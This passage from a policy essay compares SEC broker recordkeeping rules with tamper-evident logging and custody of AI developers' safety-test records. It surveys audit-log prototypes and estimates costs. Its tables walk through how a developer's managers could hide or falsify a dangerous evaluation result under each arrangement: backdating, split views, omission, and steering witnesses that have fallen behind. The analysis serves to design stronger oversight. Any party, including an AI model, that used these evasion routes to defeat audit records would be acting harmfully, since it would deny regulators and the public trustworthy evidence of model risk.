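Brokers' staff got around Rule 17a-4 by discussing business on personal phones and in apps such as WhatsApp that the firm didn't record. Regulators call these *off-channel communications*. In December 2021 J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay the SEC $125 million over them, and dozens of other firms later agreed to pay penalties too.

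The SEC has brought 95 actions and imposed $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal year 2022, according to its own figures, reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). In one of the smaller rounds, described in A-Team Insight's *SEC Penalizes Twelve Firms for Recordkeeping Lapses, Totalling $63 Million in Fines*, a firm that reported itself paid a much reduced penalty. In a larger round, 26 firms paid a combined $392.75 million. According to A-Team Insight, the SEC found that senior managers and supervisors had taken part, and that the missing messages had impeded its investigations.

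None of the measures in Rule 17a-4 could have caught this because, like hashes, they protect only records that have reached the system. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a safety lead and an executive agreeing in a private chat to log only the best run of the March test.

The SEC has since criticised its own campaign, saying in its April 2026 results that the cases identified no direct harm to investors and were a misallocation of resources. Nicodemus (2026) reports that Commissioner Mark Uyeda told a conference that the agency would no longer prioritise cases that involve only off-channel messages. FINRA was still issuing fines for them in January, according to Morgan Lewis' *Securities Enforcement Roundup* (2026).

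The rule may also become narrower. It requires brokers to keep communications about their "business as such", a phrase that has been in the rule since 1961 without a definition, according to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* (2026). The SEC plans to propose a clarification, which it has labelled deregulatory. Proskauer's *SEC 2026 Agenda Key Takeaways for Investment Advisers and Investment Companies* (2026) lists October 2026 as the expected date for the proposal, but adds that most practitioners don't consider such dates meaningful.

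The lack of harm found in these cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody can check whether a message that wasn't kept harmed anyone. But SIFMA, an industry group, has a fair complaint that the SEC gave firms no credit for honest efforts to prevent off-channel messages, and that the rule covers notes as trivial as "I am running late". Treating every stray text as a violation loses regulators goodwill and uses enforcement money they could spend on the messages that matter. An AI law could require less, such as a record of every discussion of whether a test result permits a release.

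Some of SIFMA's proposed exceptions would be harmless for a broker but would seriously weaken an AI developer's safety records. SIFMA wants the rule to exclude anything people type into AI tools, anything those tools produce, AI-written meeting transcripts, and text in shared documents. At an AI developer, the model's answers are the main evidence in a safety test, and staff probably draft much of the analysis in shared documents.

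### What AI developers could borrow

The most useful part of Rule 17a-4 to copy is the record-holder's promise to give the regulator access to the records. The record-holder files this promise with the SEC, and the broker consents in advance. If a developer merely pays a storage company to keep its safety records, the regulator isn't a party to the contract, and the developer can tell the company to say nothing. An AI law could require the same promise from anyone who stores a developer's test records, and could void any clause that allows deletion over unpaid fees.

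Rule 17a-4's retention periods would transfer easily to AI developers' safety logs, and AI laws already set retention periods for some documents. The rule that firms must be able to supply records in both human-readable and machine-readable formats would also transfer easily. The machine-readable format matters because a regulator can't check a printout against the hash of the original file.

Other parts of the system depend on FINRA, which oversees more than 3,000 firms, receives the designated third parties' promises and sends examiners to inspect the records. AI developers have no equivalent, and a promise filed with the government would be of little use without an examiner to act on it. The closest substitutes are the EU's AI Office and the annual auditors that Illinois will require from 2028.

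Brokers also keep standard records. Every firm has a blotter, so an examiner knows what to ask for and can see at once if a day is missing. AI developers design their own safety tests and change them from one model to the next, so an examiner would have to rely on the logged test plan.

Outsiders can also check a broker's blotter against the records of the exchange and of the firm on the other side of each trade. If the broker alters its blotter, the records will no longer match. US regulators also have the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database of orders and trades across the stock and options markets. Traders Magazine's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports a November proposal to bring it under the SEC's direct control. No counterparty keeps a record of a safety test that a developer runs on its own computers, so an outside copy matters more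 than it does for a trade.

The largest difference between broker-dealers and AI developers is the penalty they face. A broker-dealer must register with the SEC, which can put the firm out of business by suspending or revoking its registration. AI developers need no licence. The highest fine under Illinois's law is $3 million, which is 0.6% of the $500 million in annual revenue at which the law's heavier duties begin. A developer might rationally pay that fine rather than produce a record showing it had knowingly released a dangerous model.

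### Trusting a custodian with dangerous records

A custodian of safety records would hold more sensitive material than a broker's warehouse does, including dangerous test transcripts and reports of unfixed ways around a model's safeguards. The custodian doesn't need the model's weights, since a hash is enough to identify the version tested, but the other records would still attract spies and criminals. If several developers used the same custodian, one break-in could expose them all.

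Encryption protects the records, but someone has to hold the decryption key. If only the developer has it, the custodian, like a cloud provider storing a broker's encrypted files, can't give a regulator readable records if the developer refuses to. If the custodian has it, a thief may find the records and the key in one place.

A better arrangement is to split the decryption key with Shamir's secret sharing. The custodian stores the encrypted files, and the custodian, the auditor and the regulator each hold one share of the key. Any two shares are enough to decrypt the files, so a thief would have to steal the files and break into two organisations. The developer couldn't block access, but any two of the three could read its secrets without asking.

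The custodian also can't tell whether an encrypted file contains the March result or random bytes. An auditor could decrypt a few randomly chosen deposits every quarter and compare them with the salted hashes in the log.

Storage costs very little. If a developer runs 100 tests before a release, each with 2,000 one-megabyte transcripts, keeping the resulting 200 gigabytes for ten years would cost roughly $500 at about two cents per gigabyte a month. Most of the expense would be in guards, vetted staff and secure buildings. A custodian for brokers might spread that expense over hundreds of clients, but one for AI developers would have perhaps a dozen. It would depend on those few clients as heavily as a specialist auditor would, so the regulator might have to pay part of the fee or choose the firm.

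Keeping the records in a locked store on the developer's premises, with the custodian holding the only key, would reduce the risk of leaks. The developer could still destroy the store, but the custodian would notice, and the developer would have to explain both the broken lock and the missing record.

A second custodian would protect against the first one losing the files, going bankrupt or colluding with the developer. But it would also give thieves another target, which an extra holder of salted hashes would not. Two custodians are probably enough, and they should destroy the most dangerous transcripts once the retention period ends, unless a court or regulator has asked for them.

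## Combined designs, compared on one safety record

Custody protects a record from destruction but does nothing about a false one, and each of the other measures also has gaps, so a developer would have to combine several. No published system seems to do this yet for a developer's safety records. The closest are research prototypes from 2026 that record which tools an AI agent used, what the tools returned, and who approved each step. An agent can produce thousands of entries an hour, while a safety log may grow by a few a week, but in both cases the operator could use its own key to rewrite the log.

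### Five prototypes

The prototypes differ most in how much they rely on parties outside the operator. AuditWeave, Nakrani's library, relies on none. It chains hashes, and Nakrani leaves submitting the last hash to an independent timestamping service to future work. RuntimeGuard-AI V2, which Beshane (2026) presents in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, returns a signed receipt for each decision it records and periodically signs a Merkle root over the latest records. An auditor has to get the public key from somewhere other than the log, but no witness or timestamping authority (TSA) receives the roots.

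Racioppi's Mandato, an intermediary between agents and their tools, has a TSA timestamp its log and is meant to move to qualified timestamps. The Agent Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler and colleagues, places its roots on a public blockchain. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) combines the most safeguards. It signs the record of each run, gets a timestamp token for it, enters it in a Merkle log and has witnesses cosign the log's checkpoints.

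| System | What outsiders hold | Results | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditWeave | Nothing | 22 millionths of a second per event; all 2,000 alterations detected | An attacker who recomputes the chain |
| RuntimeGuard-AI V2 | Any receipts they kept | 0.14 milliseconds per signed record, or 16 if it reaches the disk first | Forked logs, restored old copies, key management |
| Mandato | Timestamp tokens | None yet, only a plan for measuring delay, completeness and the cost of checking | Everything |
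| Agent Flight Recorder | Roots on a blockchain | 48 millionths of a second per event; $2.30 to anchor 100,000 events; every edit, deletion, reordering and fork detected | A TSA or a public log in place of the blockchain |
| NovaFabric | Timestamp tokens and witnessed checkpoints | 3 of 3 kinds of tampering detected; 76 kilobytes per run | The witnesses, the delay from sealing a record, an attacker who adapts |

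The perfect detection scores depend on how the attacker behaves. In the Agent Flight Recorder tests, a Merkle tree caught the edit to the last entry that the hash chain had missed, but only because the test left the original tree in place. A developer rewriting its log would rebuild the tree as well. NovaFabric's checks rejected a changed field, a missing seal and an altered timestamp, but Seyedkazemi Ardebili warns that whoever holds the signing key can seal a false record and no later check will detect it. Support for keeping that key in a hardware security module (HSM) is only planned.

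The delay from saving records to disk is unlikely to matter for a safety log. Beshane found that a system can either reply at once or guarantee that the record will survive a crash. RuntimeGuard-AI V2 handled about 27,000 requests a second when it left records in memory, and about 240 when it waited for the disk. If a developer runs 100 tests with 2,000 transcripts each before a release, logging all 200,000 transcripts would take about seven seconds in memory and 14 minutes on disk. Saving to disk is worth the wait, because a developer could otherwise blame a crash for the loss of an unwelcome result. The receipt shows how the system saved the record, so an auditor who keeps a receipt for a record saved to disk can rule out that excuse.

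Bindschaedler and colleagues also compared the cost of different anchoring intervals. With one event a second on a low-cost network, anchoring every 10 events costs about $23 per 100,000 events and leaves 10 seconds between anchors. Anchoring every 1,000 events costs 23 cents and leaves about 17 minutes. Most of their events were synthetic, and the real runs they replayed contained only 38 events.

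NovaFabric's failures may be more useful to a developer than its successes. An early version left three kinds of event, including network calls and human approvals, out of every record without reporting an error. Seyedkazemi Ardebili found the gap by comparing each record with a list of the kinds of event it should have contained. Even after repairs, records contained on average 65% of the kinds on the list, partly because the software can't yet capture some of them. In a later trial with 314 machines, the server confirmed and stored all 41,774 uploads but wrote nothing to its index, because the database had no tables. A safety log could also be missing entries without any error, and the signatures on the remaining entries would still be valid, so somebody has to compare the log regularly with the test plan.

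### A second writer

All five prototypes rely on the operator's software to write down what happened. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 frameworks for running agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. The study then added a hash chain to one agent program and had it write 28 false records, half missing a reply from the model and half containing an invented sentence. The chain verified for all 28. A hash chain would also verify if an engineer falsely entered "not over" in March.

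Careful reading didn't help much to detect altered records either. When the researchers altered one detail in each of 115 records, one AI model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the honest ones. Human readers, voting in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the honest ones.

The design that worked added a *second writer*, which kept a separate log, one the agent program couldn't alter, of everything that passed between the program and the model. In one set of runs, comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. It also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used program, had left some of the model's tool calls out of 19 of its 28 records, a fault that nobody had planted.

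An auditor could do the same for a safety test by placing her own machine between the test software and the model. She could then work out the score herself from the model's answers, whatever the engineer typed. The developer's own copy of the traffic could not replace hers, because a developer that tests its own model controls both the test software and the model. In the experiment, by contrast, the company that ran the model was independent of the agent program, and its stored copy of the calls matched the second log exactly.

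When a test involves an outside service, that service could be the second writer. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that any service an agent calls should sign a receipt of what it saw, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a log with outside witnesses. For example, if a contractor hosts the network that a model tries to break into during a test, the contractor could sign receipts showing which machines the model reached. Creating a receipt took 0.45 milliseconds in Figuera's measurements, which used a mock log on one laptop. An agent that calls no outside service leaves no receipts, and a service can collude with the operator. No service has adopted the scheme yet.

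### The March result under six arrangements

In this example, the model scores over the danger threshold in the March evaluation, and an engineer logs the result at 09:05. The developer signs a checkpoint every hour, so the 10:00 checkpoint is the first to cover the result. The developer itself is the one cheating, with its managers acting together.

The regulator has named one log in advance and rejects any checkpoint that lacks the signatures or tokens the arrangement requires. If there are witnesses, they have followed the log since before its first entry. The custodian receives a readable copy of each new record with every checkpoint. The auditor visits once a year and reruns some of the tests.

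Each cell gives whose help the managers need, followed by how long they can act without any outsider.

| Act | Key in a file | Key in the developer's HSM | Any 3 of 5 staff sign | Outside TSA | 5 of 7 witnesses | Witnesses, auditor and custodian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing or backdating an entry | Nobody; no limit | Nobody; no limit | 3 signers; no limit | The TSA; 1 hour | 3 to 5 witnesses; 1 hour | 3 to 5 witnesses and the custodian; 1 hour |
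| Showing a split view | Nobody; no limit | Nobody; no limit | 3 signers; no limit | Nobody; no limit | 3 witnesses; no time | 3 witnesses and the custodian; no time |
| Leaving the result out | Nobody; no limit | Nobody; no limit | Nobody; no limit | Nobody; no limit | Nobody; no limit | The auditor, if the plan lists the test; until her visit |
| Destroying the record | Nobody; no limit | Nobody; no limit | Nobody; no limit | Nobody; no limit | Nobody; no limit | The custodian; 1 hour |
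| Entering a false result | Nobody; no limit | Nobody; no limit | The engineer, if he deceives the signers; no limit | Nobody; no limit | Nobody; no limit | The auditor, if she reruns the test; until her visit |

The first two columns are identical because the HSM signs whatever its owner submits. An HSM would change the result only if it ran software that rejects inconsistent checkpoints and an auditor had watched the company set it up.

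The third column looks better than the first two, but all five signers work for the company and may obey the chief executive. She needs no signature to delete a record or keep a result out of the log. If a result is false, the engineer who ran the test may be the only person who knows, and the other signers may approve it in good faith.

With a TSA, the managers can't rewrite the log in June, because the altered checkpoints would need tokens dated March. But if they are already worried in March, they can still easily create a split view by starting two logs before 10:00 and having both stamped every hour.

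The managers need three to five dishonest witnesses to get an altered log cosigned, depending on how many of the seven are up to date. If all seven have cosigned every checkpoint, the managers need five. But the rule requires only five cosignatures, so the developer could stop sending checkpoints to two witnesses just before the March result. In June those two would still be at the earlier checkpoint and would honestly cosign an altered log that extends it, so three dishonest witnesses would be enough. The regulator can guard against this by asking why two witnesses fell behind. A split view gives the managers no period in which they can alter the log on their own, because neither version counts until five witnesses have cosigned it.

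None of the arrangements covers the time before the first checkpoint. Even under the last arrangement, the managers can change "over" to "not over" between 09:05 and 10:00. Only a second writer running during the test would cover that period.

The row for destruction omits a difference between the TSA and the witnesses. If the developer deletes its log and its tokens, the TSA's archive doesn't show whose tokens they were, so outsiders may have no proof that the log ever reached a given length. Witnesses keep the size and root of the last checkpoint they signed, so they can prove that entries are missing, but not what those entries contained.

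In the last column, only the auditor can catch a false or missing result. She reruns only some of the tests, so she may well miss a false result, and she can spot a missing one only if the logged plan includes the test. The custodian can't catch a false result because it stores whatever it receives. After the auditor has countersigned a result, the managers would also need her help to change it, because her signature covers its hash.

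Adding a TSA to the witnesses would change only the first row. To alter an entry after the first hour, the managers would then need the TSA's help as well as the witnesses'. The TSA would not help against a split view, because it would stamp both versions. Adding the five internal signers to the witnesses would not add another outsider whose help the managers would need.

The table would look different if the cheat were one engineer or an intruder. The HSM would keep that person from copying the key, and the 3-of-5 rule would force them to deceive or recruit two other signers, or three if they aren't a signer. A developer needs these internal measures as well, because one dishonest employee is much more likely than dishonest management.

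### What the fullest arrangement would cost

Computing is the cheapest part. *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API*, an announcement of software for public logs of website certificates, puts the cost of accepting new entries in the cloud at less than $5,000 a year. Valsorda (2026), in *Public Geomys Tuscolo stats*, reports that one such log runs on two processor cores, 300 megabytes of memory and 260 gibibytes of disk. A safety log would need far less because it would have few entries and few readers.

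There is no market price yet for witnessing or storing an AI developer's safety records, so the estimate below assumes three major releases a year, each with 200 gigabytes of transcripts. It also assumes a custodian with ten staff who each cost $200,000 a year and together serve a dozen developers.

| Item | Cost per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Running the log | Under $5,000 | The figure for certificate logs |
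| Storing the transcripts | About $1,400 after ten years of deposits | Two cents per gigabyte a month |
| The custodian's staff | About $170,000 | A twelfth of $2 million |
| The auditor | $1 million or more | Brundage and colleagues' estimate for an audit that reruns tests |
| The developer's own staff | About $300,000 | One full-time post, including overheads |

The total is about $1.5 million a year, or 0.3% of the $500 million in revenue at which Illinois's heavier duties begin. The staff figures could easily be wrong by half. The total excludes fees for the HSM, timestamps and witnesses, which are probably small compared with the audit. A second custodian would add about $170,000.

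In practice, the post in the last row would be split among several people. Two engineers would have to share responsibility for the hourly checkpoints so that the log doesn't stop when one is on holiday. If the safety lead spends 15 minutes reading and signing each of 100 results per release, that takes 75 hours a year. Somebody also has to compare the log with the test plan before each release and investigate whenever a witness refuses to sign. The auditor's visit would probably take the most time, since staff have to explain the tests to her and prepare the model for reruns.

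Finding seven witnesses may be harder than paying them. Certificate logs are cheap to run too, yet Valsorda calls the list of independent operators "uncomfortably short". transparency.dev warns that Google's development witnesses may be reset at any time without notice. A witness that has lost its records accepts the next checkpoint it receives, so a developer that knew of a reset could get it to accept an altered log. The developer would therefore need contracts that require each witness to keep its records, back them up and report any loss to the regulator.

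Large developers will soon have to pay part of this cost anyway, because Illinois's annual audits start in 2028. The fullest arrangement would cost them about half a million dollars a year more, plus whatever the auditor charges for rerunning tests.
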